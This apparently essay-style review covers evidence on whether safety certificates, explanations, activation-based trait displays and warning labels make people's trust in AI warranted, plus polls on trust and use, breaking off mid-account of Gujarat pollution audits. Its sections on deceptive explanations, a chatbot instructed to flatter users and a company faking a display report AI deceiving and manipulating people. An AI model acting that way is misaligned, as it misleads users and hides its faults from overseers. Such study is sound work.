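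The participants had no reason to think that the researcher's labels were false, and a sensible person with no other information would have relied on them. But the results don't show that this trust was warranted, because Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust requires a change in the system itself, and these experiments changed only the label.

One experiment did vary the quality of the system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of a research paper with the same title, describes how 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Some had a reliable system and some an unreliable one, and either kind could come with a certificate. Before using the system, people who saw a certificate trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, people's trust depended mainly on how well the system worked. An unreliable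 system disappointed people more if it had a certificate, which lowered their trust further.

This is encouraging where people can see mistakes for themselves, because experience then corrects the trust created by a misleading certificate. It is less reassuring about rare failures. If a system fails badly once in every 100 uses, about 90% of people who use it ten times will never see a failure. They will have to rely on the certificate, which in this experiment raised trust before people knew whether the system was reliable. According to the summary, people with certified systems were also better at accepting correct advice, particularly when the system was unreliable.

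Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a real market. Participants did three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each of ten rounds they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. One group knew nothing about individual systems, another could see each system's accuracy, and a third could also see the quality of its data.

Seeing the accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems, enough to make up for a doubling in the number of bad ones. It did not make them use AI more often, so the information would have looked useless if only adoption had been measured, even though people were making better choices. Even people with full information delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they did about 20% worse than if they had always delegated. Good evidence can therefore improve people's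 choices and still leave them using AI less than would benefit them.

### An experiment that would test warrant

The scores that Erlei and colleagues showed people were always true. An auditor's certificate can be wrong, and the main question for safety labels is whether people rely on them less when they are wrong more often. An experiment could test this by combining real differences in quality with auditors who make mistakes:

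1. Build 100 AI systems for a task with known answers. Make 70 of them sound and give the other 30 a costly fault that appears too rarely for users to notice.
2. Have two auditors test every system. As in the earlier hospital example, the strict auditor passes 95% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones, and the lax auditor passes 98% and 90%.
3. Assign participants at random to a market with strict certificates, lax certificates or none. The two certificates look identical, but half the people in each certified market also see the auditor's past record.
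4. Pay participants for correct answers, deduct money when a fault strikes, and let them do the task themselves if they prefer.
5. Partway through, secretly damage some of the sound systems, have the auditors retest them, and record whether people stop using them.

Suppose people use a certified system 80% of the time and an uncertified one 30% of the time, whichever auditor is at work. The results would be:

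| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Use of sound systems | about 78% | 79% |
| Use of unsound systems | 40% | 75% |

The certificate is equally persuasive in both markets, but it steers people away from unsound systems only in the strict one. Most label experiments measure only the gap between 80% and 30%, which is the same in both columns.

The participants who can see the auditor's record provide the more demanding test. As in the hospital example, a certified system is 92% likely to be sound under the strict auditor and 72% likely under the lax one. The researchers could therefore set the payments so that using a certified system is worthwhile only under the strict auditor. If people who know the record use systems certified by the lax auditor much less than those certified by the strict one, their trust responds to the evidence. If they use both equally, the critics' fear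 of safety theatre is justified, at least for these people and this task. Detecting a fairly small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups would take about 400 people in each.

Tausch and colleagues suggest studying professionals who buy AI systems for banks, since they may understand quality checks better than the public does. Brundage and colleagues' case for audits rests largely on such buyers, but none of these experiments set out to recruit them.

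## Experiments on explanations and disclosure

In experiments, explanations tend to raise people's trust in AI, though not by much. They should also be a better guide than certificates to which systems deserve trust, because people can judge an explanation for themselves instead of relying on an inspector. Fewer studies have checked whether explanations lead people to trust the right systems, and some of those found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI when it was wrong.

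### How much explanations raise trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is weak by the usual conventions, though Atf and Lewis call it moderate. Explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. If explainability and trust both followed a bell curve, about 56% of people with a more explainable system than average would report above-average trust, compared with 44% of everyone else. The results also varied a lot between studies, and chance explains only about a fifth of that variation, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular explanation will affect trust.

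Some recent experiments found clearer effects. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), people had more trust in an AI that reviews code when it tied its reasons to specific changes in the code than when it gave little or no explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested 128 people on charts meant to show how an AI reached its decision. When a language model added a written explanation of the chart, people felt that they understood the decision better, and their trust rose by about 0.39 standard deviations. That feeling seemed to account for at least part of the extra trust. But people can feel that they understand an AI without understanding it, as with the saliency maps that traced the outline of a bird.

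As with certificates, average trust cannot show whether explanations help people tell good systems from bad ones. An explanation that raised trust in a good system and lowered it in a bad one could leave the average unchanged. A misleading explanation that raised trust in both would look like a success.

### When the AI is wrong

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, used a design that could have told these cases apart. Participants reviewed loan applications with help from two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other, which Sunny had deliberately trained on partly random data, about 65% accurate. Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was:

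| Explanation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Which facts mattered most | 3.51 |
| More detail and context | 3.87 |
| Interactive, with questions the user could ask | 4.22 |

Only 15 people took part, so on average fewer than four saw each kind of explanation. A comparison of four groups would normally need well over 100 people to detect a medium-sized effect. Sunny also gives no separate trust figures for the good and bad systems, which matter most here. The paper reports that people with expert knowledge of AI adjusted their trust to each system's quality, and that participants accepted the bad system more readily when they could follow or question its reasoning. If the second finding held up in a larger study, it would support the critics, because the explanation did not make the bad system more accurate.

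A larger experiment did measure how people responded to good and bad advice. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. The score was accurate for three applicants and about 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores. The researchers expected the explanations to expose the errors, because participants could compare the stated reasons with the CV.

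People noticed that something was wrong with the inaccurate scores, and they trusted the system less when it gave them. But those who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. Warranted trust requires people to follow good advice more closely than bad advice, and explanations reduced that difference.

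One possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without checking what it says. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, cites an experiment that led to this conclusion. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

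### Specialists who trusted the AI more than themselves

Specialists might do better, since they know what good reasoning in their field looks like. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who look for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. The professionals scored recordings alone, with an AI that only marked likely arousals, and with a version that also showed its confidence and the signals behind each mark. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their trust in the explained AI at 8.8 on average, in their own manual scoring at 8.4, and in the unexplained AI at 7.3.

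The case for trusting the explained AI over the professionals' own work depends on the standard used for scoring. When the standard was records from the clinic whose data had trained the AI, AI help raised the professionals' average score from 0.42 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false arousals. Explanations improved results by about 30% over the unexplained AI when the professionals used the AI to check work they had already done. But when Kraft and colleagues compared everyone with a consensus of several human scorers, AI help brought no measurable gain.

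The professionals agreed with one another only slightly more than would be expected by chance. That makes any trust rating hard to judge, including the 8.4 they gave their own scoring, which may also have been too high.

One participant said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, although this person's own results were poor in most sessions. Kraft and colleagues regard this as a strong sign of misplaced trust. In the last session, which had no explanations, the same person looked only at events the AI had flagged, accepted nearly all of them, and still got the most accurate count of any participant.

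The participants' impressions also differed from the measurements. One thought explanations made the work much faster, but sessions with explanations typically took about twice as long. Six of the eight preferred to have the AI's help from the start, though their counts were more accurate when they used it afterwards as a check. Eight people are too few to show how common any of this is among specialists.

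### Showing users what happens inside a chatbot

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have brought mechanistic interpretability to ordinary users. They built a display that turns a chatbot's activations into scores for traits such as empathy and flattery. For empathy, they recorded the model's activations during empathetic and unempathetic replies, and subtracted the average for the second group from the average for the first. The result is a direction, **v**, that points towards empathy. They then took the activations **a** from just before the chatbot's next reply and calculated how far they pointed in that direction:

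s = (**a** · **v**) / |**v**|²

Take a made-up example with only two numbers in each list: **a** = (3, 1) and **v** = (2, 0). The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. The bottom is the squared length of **v**: 2² + 0² = 4. The score is 6 / 4 = 1.5, meaning that the activations reach one and a half times as far towards empathy as **v** does. The 1 in **a** has no effect because the matching number in **v** is 0. A negative score would indicate a lack of empathy.

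Raw scores for different traits are not comparable, so the researchers rescaled them using the most extreme scores they could produce in tests. If the most empathetic test conversation had scored 3, the display would show a score of 1.5 as 50%.

#### The first study: more trust, same behaviour

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 Americans to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its standing instructions. About half of them saw a circular chart of the traits their instructions would produce, while the others saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with the bot and could revise the instructions. The study used an earlier version of the formula, which divides by |**v**| instead of |**v**|².

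Before seeing the chart, participants had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less flattery, than the scores showed.

Afterwards, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for the others. A gap that large would arise about 4% of the time if the chart had no effect. However, the chart group had been slightly more trusting before seeing it, and the rise in trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the evidence that the chart raised trust is weak.

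The chart had no detectable effect on what people did. Both groups wrote about 1.6 versions of their instructions on average and ended up with similar chatbots. They were also equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. But people who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and were even keener to have it again.

Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, or the session too short, for the chart to change anyone's design. They see it as a good sign that trust rose but people's confidence that they could predict the chatbot did not. A critic could reply that the chart, like safety theatre, pleased people without teaching them anything they could use.

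The chart was also least reliable for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, which was one of the traits that mattered most for safety. When the researchers wrote test instructions calling for different levels of a trait, the level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. A truthful rating on the chart therefore gave users little reason to trust the chatbot. Still, the chart could give a useful warning. One participant who had asked for honesty saw from the chart that the chatbot gave it little priority, and then received false information.

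#### The second study: better judgement, with a catch

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, improved the display and tested it on 246 people. The new version covered six traits, and the level set in the test instructions explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for each. Participants read a chatbot's instructions, predicted its traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated how it had behaved. Everyone did this once without a display. In a second session, with a different chatbot, the researchers assigned people at random to one of three groups:

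- 81 had no display;
- 85 saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, which never changed;
- 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a history of each trait and an alert for the biggest change.

The researchers compared people's ratings with the scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone whose rating was off by 0.6 on every trait would have an error of 0.6. In the first session, the average error was about 0.6 before the chat and slightly higher after it, so talking to the chatbot did not help people rate it more accurately.

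In the second session, people with either chart had smaller errors than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the updating chart than with the fixed one. The charts helped most with a chatbot instructed to play any character the user proposed, whose behaviour was harder to predict. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot (by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more (by 0.27), although their judgement was no better. Neither confidence nor trust rose significantly among people with a chart. Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts tempered overconfidence, but they base this on a significant change in one group and none in the others, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the changes.

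However, the researchers measured accuracy against the same scores that the charts displayed. They argue that participants could not simply copy the answers, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart showed one moment at a time. That is fair, but the study still shows only that people's ratings moved closer to the scores, which means they judged the chatbot better only if the scores are right.

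In one conversation, a participant who ignored the chart found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the study counted the participant's rating as a large error. But the replies did sound supportive. The score may have reflected a coldness in the chatbot's internal state that did not show in its words, or it may have been wrong. The researchers had checked their scores against written instructions, and three people had confirmed a sample of those, but this does not show which explanation is right for this conversation. The researchers could have tested the scores further by having independent raters read the transcripts, or by asking the chatbot factual questions on which flattery would produce a wrong answer.

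### Explanations that are false

Karny and colleagues warn that a company could alter such a display, for instance by making its chatbot look less prone to flattery than it is. Research on false explanations suggests that many users would not notice.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested chatbots that gave false reasons for their answers. According to MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), deceptive reasoning could make people believe false information more than they did without AI, and could change their minds more often than honest reasoning did. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reported on 1,192 participants.

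Karny and colleagues cite this work as evidence that even unfaithful explanations raise trust in AI. The evidence is indirect, because people can believe a claim without trusting the system that made it. A deceptive explanation, which argues for something false, also differs from an unfaithful one, which may accompany a correct answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a more relevant study, by Lakkaraju and Bastani, as showing that plausible but incorrect explanations can manipulate trust. Karny and colleagues also cite two studies in which written explanations raised trust and presentation mattered more than correctness.

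Danry and colleagues found, however, that explanations with faulty logic were less credible and less persuasive. Readers can often tell when a conclusion does not follow from the reasons given, but they have much more trouble telling whether the reasons are true, especially when those reasons concern computations they cannot see. A false account of a model's inner workings can be logical, so checking its logic would not expose it.

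### Admitting that AI did the work

Disclosure can lower trust, depending on what someone discloses. In 13 experiments with over 5,000 people, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who admit to using AI for their work lose some of others' trust. Students might, for example, trust a lecturer less if she tells them that a chatbot graded their essays.

Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person who used the AI, not in the AI or the company that built it, so their results do not show whether openness about AI safety also lowers trust. The students may think the lecturer has been lazy even if they are sure that the chatbot grades accurately. They also do not learn from the lecturer's admission how well anyone tested the chatbot. To study safety transparency, researchers could have every lecturer admit to using the chatbot but give only some of the students its test results.

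### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

A warning about a known fault is closer to safety transparency. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner also warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's added that such flattery can harm relationships and well-being.

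The table gives the effect of each banner, in standard deviations, compared with no label:

| | "AI" label only | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no significant effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no significant effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no significant effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
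| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less, which was appropriate because it was flattering them. But none of the effects in the last two rows was statistically significant. People who were warned were still about as convinced that they had done nothing wrong as people who weren't, and felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which a warning does not change.

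The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The effects on trust were small, and the data cannot rule out similarly sized effects on people's belief that they were in the right. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. For the strongest warning, they could rule out an improvement of that size in people's willingness to make amends, but not in their belief that they were in the right.

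The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot for comparison. If the warning lowered trust in an honest chatbot just as much, it would be making people warier in general rather than helping them tell honest chatbots from dishonest ones.

### What people say and what they do

Professionals' reliance on AI also doesn't always match their trust in it. Kraft and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and others in which clinicians said they were sceptical of advice from AI but relied on it anyway. In another study they cite, by Prinster and others, the type of explanation changed how much radiologists relied on an AI, mostly without their noticing. Asking those radiologists whether explanations had influenced them would probably have produced the wrong answer.

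*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that people's first impression of a system can shape how they think about it later, so a single measurement of trust is hard to interpret.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring how well people perform with the AI's help. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of studies that did this. People generally did better with an AI that gave explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with an AI that gave none. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The kind of explanation made no significant difference on its own.

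Some designs seem to help people rely on AI more wisely. According to studies cited in *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations work better when they show where and why an AI might fail than when they only describe its reasoning. People also follow bad advice less often if they have to engage with an explanation before deciding. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends asking users why the AI's advice might be wrong.

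The same review quotes an experiment which found that, when the AI was making mistakes, "people performed best in conditions that they preferred and trusted the least". A company that chose the explanations its customers trusted most could therefore be choosing those that led to the worst decisions.

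## What surveys say about trust and use

Surveys can show whether people who distrust AI use it less than others do. If they use it just as much, raising their trust will not speed up adoption.

The best surveys use probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of accepting anyone who signs up. The two methods can give very different results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a sign-up poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked its randomly selected panel the same question, 3% agreed.

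### American and British opinion in 2026

Roser compares five American surveys with probability samples. In all five, more people are negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew's results for June, and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports Gallup's from May. Both pollsters offered a middle answer, unlike Quinnipiac University's March telephone poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

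| Survey | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup | 39% more harm than good | 52% | 9% more good than harm |
| Quinnipiac | 55% more harm than good | not offered | 34% more good than harm |

A journalist could truthfully write that pessimists outnumber optimists by almost six to one, or by less than two to one.

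When Pew first asked its question in 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. Pew worded the question slightly differently then, so the comparison is not exact. Almost all the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was becoming famous, and the overall share has stayed between 50% and 52% since. While the overall share held steady, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

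Public concern about AI did not fall between 2023 and 2026, even though governments set up testing institutes and developers published longer and longer safety reports. Confidence in the companies did not rise either. *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. These results count against the idea that safety testing builds public trust. Most people have probably never heard of the tests, and opinion might have worsened without them, since AI also grew more powerful and more visible. Still, any effect on national opinion was either small or cancelled out by something else.

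British opinion looks less one-sided. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. It asked them to rate AI's impact on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and 58% chose a number from 4 to 7. Only 8% chose 1, and 2% chose 10. About a fifth of the adults at those addresses took part, so the results may under-represent people with little interest in technology.

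### Trust in companies, their leaders and the government

*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, October 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular than AI companies. YouGov surveys people who signed up to its panel, so these figures are less reliable than DSIT's.

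Distrust extends to the leaders of AI companies. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, describes a CNBC poll that asked 1,088 young people about nine prominent figures. A majority distrusted each of them, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp. The article doesn't mention that the poll covered only young people, a detail reported by the technology site TechSpot.

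According to TechSpot, 30% trusted Elon Musk to act responsibly and 24% trusted Anthropic's Amodei. Anthropic publishes far more safety evidence than most companies, but this gave Amodei no visible advantage in the poll. The ratings may reflect fame more than conduct. Karp's figures for trust and distrust add up to 100%, so the poll apparently offered no "don't know" option, and people who had never heard of him had to choose one or the other.

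Americans' confidence in government oversight of AI seems to depend on who is in office. Gottfried and colleagues compared surveys from August 2024, under a Democratic president, and February 2026, under a Republican one. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The two parties may want different things from regulation, but it seems unlikely that both groups were responding to better information about its quality. A government testing institute could do excellent work and still lose many people's trust after an election.

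### Why use has risen anyway

The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although Pew changed the question's wording slightly. Trust did not rise with use. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 21% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, virtually unchanged since April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%, and the share who thought it did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%.

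The pattern in Britain is similar. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust. In DSIT's larger sample, 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, and three-quarters of those users did so at least weekly. That is about 44% of all adults, close to YouGov's figure.

The simplest explanation is that casual use, such as asking a chatbot for a birthday poem, does not require much trust. Pew's question also measures worry about AI in general, and a teacher can worry that AI will destroy jobs while using it to draft letters. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* reports that 68% of adults who were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI used it at least occasionally, about the same proportion as among adults in general.

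People may also trust themselves to handle a product even if they distrust its maker. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, a commercial poll, Americans on balance trusted themselves, their families and their friends but distrusted every other group listed, including AI companies.

#### Evidence that trust matters for everyday use

*What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), a Tony Blair Institute survey of 3,727 UK adults, found that 38% saw a lack of trust in generative AI's content as a barrier to using it, the most common answer. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. Weekly users were still more optimistic after the institute adjusted for age, income, education and other differences.

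The institute acknowledges that people who like AI may use it more, or that using it may lead people to like it. Age makes the 38% figure harder to interpret. Younger people named distrust as a barrier more often than older people did, yet in DSIT's survey at least 75% of adults under 45 had used generative AI recently, compared with 18% of those aged 75 to 84. Younger users may respond to distrust more by double-checking answers than by avoiding AI. Distrust could also make them use AI less, which a count of users would not show. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* suggests that many people do limit their use.

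Trust and use are also correlated across countries. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) plots trust in AI against its intentional use at work. India and Nigeria rank highest on both, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are low on both. But these countries differ in many other ways, including age and income, so the chart is weak evidence that either causes the other.

People who do not use AI can say why. Pew asked American non-users about five possible reasons for avoiding chatbots, and DSIT asked British non-users a similar question about AI:

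| Reason | US, "major reason" | UK |
|---|---|---|
| No interest, or prefer to do things without AI | 60% | 44% |
| Privacy | 54% | 33% |
| Doubts about accuracy | 45% | 31% |
| Not knowing how to use it, or not knowing enough about it | 29% | 32% |

Non-users who gave inaccuracy as a major reason for not using chatbots make up about 23% of all American adults. This is a generous estimate of how many people better proof of accuracy could win over, because many of them probably had other reasons too. Only 20% of non-users said they were at least somewhat likely to try a chatbot in the next year. Pew's list of reasons didn't include dangerous abilities or missing safety tests, so the survey doesn't measure how many people avoid chatbots because of them.

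#### High-stakes decisions

Distrust may matter more when mistakes are serious. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, only 18% of UK adults trusted AI to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust it to act for them without their approval. Americans also use chatbots less for sensitive purposes. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of adults used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support.

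This fits the claim, but people need medical advice less often than they need to look something up. 20% of adults is about two in five chatbot users, which is a lot if distrust is supposed to keep people from using AI for serious matters.

The purpose of a system may matter as much as the stakes. The Tony Blair Institute cites research in which the British public saw clear benefits in using AI to assess cancer risk but was sceptical about using it to assess people for jobs or welfare. In Ipsos surveys, people comfortable with AI that improves traffic flow outnumbered those uncomfortable with it by 53 percentage points. For AI that targets political advertising, the uncomfortable group was larger by 57 points. A missed tumour is at least as serious as a lost job application, so people seem to consider who benefits as well as how bad a mistake would be.

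None of these figures covers the hospital managers and bankers who decide whether to buy AI for high-stakes work. Distrust may hold back such purchases, but public opinion polls can't confirm that.

#### Political opposition

People who cannot avoid AI by refusing a product can still oppose it politically. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 65% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, and proof that a chatbot is safe would not address either concern.

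Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Roser, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If these worries affect votes and laws, distrust could slow AI down even while more people use it. Better safety evidence might then speed adoption by reassuring voters who already use chatbots.

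### What people say would raise their trust

When pollsters ask what would help them trust AI, people mostly choose more oversight. The Tony Blair Institute cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which more than 70% of UK adults said stricter laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. In an earlier survey by Gallup and Bentley University, covered by HR Dive, Americans said it would help if businesses were open about how they use AI and clear about data privacy. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's 2025 global study, people also said they would be more willing to trust AI if assurance mechanisms, such as outside checks, were in place.

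People also care who does the testing. Brundage and colleagues cite a poll in which people preferred testing by independent experts to testing by the government or by the companies themselves. Similarly, in DSIT's survey, 75% of UK adults trusted university scientists to give accurate information about science and technology, but only 38% trusted ministers and members of parliament. AISI is in an odd position because it employs researchers but belongs to DSIT, a government department.

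In the CNBC poll of young people, only 36% thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI. Respondents may still want experts to run safety tests, because a person can want scientists to measure a risk and elected politicians to decide how much of it to accept.

These answers are a poor guide to what people would do. Respondents can support a safeguard without facing the higher price or delay that a real audit could cause. They also learn about the safeguard from the question, while real customers may never learn that an audit took place. And people who would feel more comfortable may already be using AI, in which case reassuring them would add no new users.

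Survey respondents also often support different safeguards at similar rates. DSIT asked whether the government should legislate to make AI safer, make its development more transparent, reduce bias and stop it from replacing jobs. Between 71% and 80% agreed with each. This broad support matters politically, but it doesn't show which measure would change anyone's behaviour. In the FinBot experiment, neither a certificate nor a mathematical proof raised trust, although people commonly say they want such checks.

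A pollster could get a more useful answer by, for instance, selling people either a chatbot for £10 a month or an independently audited version for £12, whichever they choose. The sales would show how many people value the audit enough to pay £2 a month more for it, but not how good the audit was.

### Company surveys on trust and returns

Consulting firms claim that trust also pays off for businesses. *The AI trust dividend*, written by Bates and Henderson (2026) for the accounting and consulting firm PwC, reports that listed companies with the fewest "trust concerns" returned nine percentage points more to shareholders over 12 months than those with the most. It also reports that the companies getting the most value from AI were 1.7 times as likely as others to have a framework for using it responsibly.

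These correlations have other plausible explanations. A company with rising profits has fewer unhappy customers and investors, and more money to spend on a responsible AI team. Some industries may have both high returns and strict internal controls. Bates and Henderson report no adjustment for industry or size, and do not say whether the trust concerns behind the nine-point figure were about AI.

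PwC's article promotes the firm's own trust services, and several of its case studies describe work PwC did for clients. KPMG sells similar services, so its survey also calls for caution.

PwC's case study of a British bank is more informative than its figure for shareholder returns. The bank wanted to give its staff an AI assistant, so it worked with PwC to test more than 1,400 of the assistant's outputs. Better prompts and other fixes then raised accuracy on complex tasks from 40% to 85%, and the bank introduced the assistant with extra controls. If this account is right, testing helped adoption mainly by improving the product rather than by persuading people. But this is a single success story, and it comes from PwC, which was paid to help.

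The article also gives a reason to doubt that trust is the main obstacle for businesses. In PwC's survey of chief executives, 56% said that AI had neither raised their revenue nor cut their costs. Such a company might hold back even if it trusted AI completely. To separate the effects of distrust and poor returns, researchers could recruit companies that are considering the same AI product, pay for an independent audit at a random half of them, and see whether those companies deploy it sooner than the rest.

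### Whether the distrust is deserved

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% of Americans said they could trust AI-generated information only sometimes or hardly ever. That is probably too little trust if chatbots answer 95% of questions correctly, but about right if they get half of them wrong. The poll cannot show which is the case because pollsters do not check the chatbots' answers.

Respondents may not have the same technology in mind. When Pew asked Americans what kind of AI they thought of first, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Someone thinking of a fake video and someone thinking of a program that reads scans can give opposite answers and both be right. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, a question about "AI" in general does not specify a contract.

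In figures that Stanford HAI collected, 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of US adults. The experts know more about the technology, but many have built careers on it, so the gap could arise because the public knows too little or because the experts are too optimistic.

Surveys would be more useful if pollsters compared people's opinions of a specific product with its known record. They could ask users of one chatbot how often they think it makes mistakes on the kinds of question they ask, then test it on those questions. They could also survey the same people before and after news of a serious failure, to see whether trust falls only for the product that failed or also for safer rivals. If it fell equally for all of them, people would not be telling the products apart, and careful companies would lose trust because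 of a careless company's mistake.

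## What audits and seals did in other industries

Pollsters who ask people whether they trust a product seldom check whether it deserves their trust. Economists have checked this in older industries by measuring how much a factory pollutes or how much spam a website sends, then comparing the result with the auditor's report or the website's seal. They found that outside checks can be accurate or nearly worthless, depending largely on what the auditor gains or loses by telling the truth. There is much less evidence that good checks lead people to use the products or services that were checked more.

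### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper there were safeguards, such as a limit of three consecutive years for an audit firm at the same factory and the regulator's power to disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

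Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state regulator. They took 473 factories in two regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

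- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory could not replace him.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

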